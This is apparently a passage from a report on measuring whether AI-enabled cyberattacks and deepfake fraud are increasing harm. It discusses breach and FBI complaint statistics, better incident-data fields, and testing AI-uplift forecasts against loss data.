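In April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a framework for comparing growth in harm with growth in exposure. Analysts using it state who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm they are counting and over what period. They classify a trend as escalating if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and as mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling. They can also call a trend unclassifiable when the evidence is too poor.

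A later version of the paper used the framework to compare how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks in the year to October 2025 and in the year before. In Verizon's data, breaches across the financial sector rose 40%, from 927 to 1,300, but those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data.

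Most of the victims had no recorded size, and knowing their sizes could easily reverse the apparent fall in breaches at large firms. Breaches with no recorded victim size rose from 648 in the first year to 892 in the second. If the same share of these hit large firms in both years, and that share was above about 27%, total breaches at large firms rose.

The data on exposure were even worse. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate that 1,500 to 2,500 financial firms were large enough, but they could not estimate how many attacks those firms faced, because failed attacks go unreported. No source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector involved it, so even a perfect count of attacks would not have shown how many used AI.

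They concluded that the trend was unclassifiable. This is better than choosing whichever of the two breach counts seemed more plausible, but it gives a regulator no warning. They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes, although complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud had risen from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year.

### What better data would need

**Exposure.** Every count of incidents needs a matching count of what attackers could have hit, such as policies, firms or computers, grouped by size. In the financial example, recording each victim's size would have shown whether breaches at large firms in Verizon's data rose or fell. Counts of blocked attacks from a fixed set of sensors would also help, because they come closer to measuring attempts.

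Each record should give the dates when the attack occurred, was discovered, was reported and was entered in the database. Analysts could then distinguish a rise in attacks from a change in reporting speed. If records of victims of the same campaign shared an identifier, analysts could also count the campaign once, which would greatly reduce overdispersion.

A yes-or-no field for AI involvement would be misleading, because "no" could mean that investigators found no AI use or that nobody looked. The field should distinguish between confirmed use, suspected use, no sign of use after an investigation, and no investigation. It should also record what the AI did, since translating a ransom note and finding a new flaw are very different kinds of help.

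The FBI has started to publish data of this kind. Its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of the 73,000 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, and these accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion lost. The figures reflect what victims noticed or suspected, so they would rise if people simply became more aware of deepfakes.

Before looking at new data, the analyst should publish the expected trend, the size of rise to detect, the correction for overdispersion and the acceptable rate of false alarms. In the CISA example, the same 2026 data produce an alarm in October if the analyst expects the list to stay level, but probably no alarm if the analyst expects it to grow by 30%. An analyst who chose the expected trend after seeing the counts could get either result.

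### Can losses correct a forecast?

There is a strong case that loss data can only confirm what forecasters already know. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Attackers used them in WannaCry that May and NotPetya that June. Anyone tracking capabilities had a warning in April, but the first clear sign in the loss data was WannaCry itself. When a few events cause most of the damage, losses may not rise noticeably until one of those events has happened, which is too late for a warning to help prevent it.

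Forecasts need correcting, and expert opinion alone is a poor way to do it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* acknowledges that SaferAI has not yet validated its models against real incident data. The models also assume that defences stay the same and that the number of attacks doesn't depend on how profitable each one is. A commenter objected that attackers will rush to a profitable method and victims will then improve their security, so experts should estimate total damage directly. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree, but accepted that its models don't capture these reactions well. Records of real attacks do reflect them, because they show what happened after attackers and victims had responded.

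Payment data provide a partial check on the ransomware forecast. Murray and colleagues calculated that each group of ten attackers would collect about $2.1 million a year without AI. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware business earned at that rate, ransoms would total about $600 million, compared with $813 million in payments recorded worldwide for 2024. The totals are reasonably close for such a rough estimate. This supports the forecast's baseline but doesn't test its multipliers for AI.

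Loss data can also test the multipliers, but are better for ruling out a large effect than for finding a small one. Suppose the forecast is that breaches will double, and a database goes from 214 malicious breaches one year to 260 the next. Allowing for an overdispersion factor of 3.5, the rise is only 1.1 standard errors above zero, so it could easily be chance. But it is almost three standard errors below a doubling, so if the records are complete, this one year of data makes the forecast very hard to defend.

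The rejected forecast could still be right about attackers, because better defences can hide a large uplift. Loss data could test how much AI had helped attackers only if forecasters also predicted how defenders would respond.
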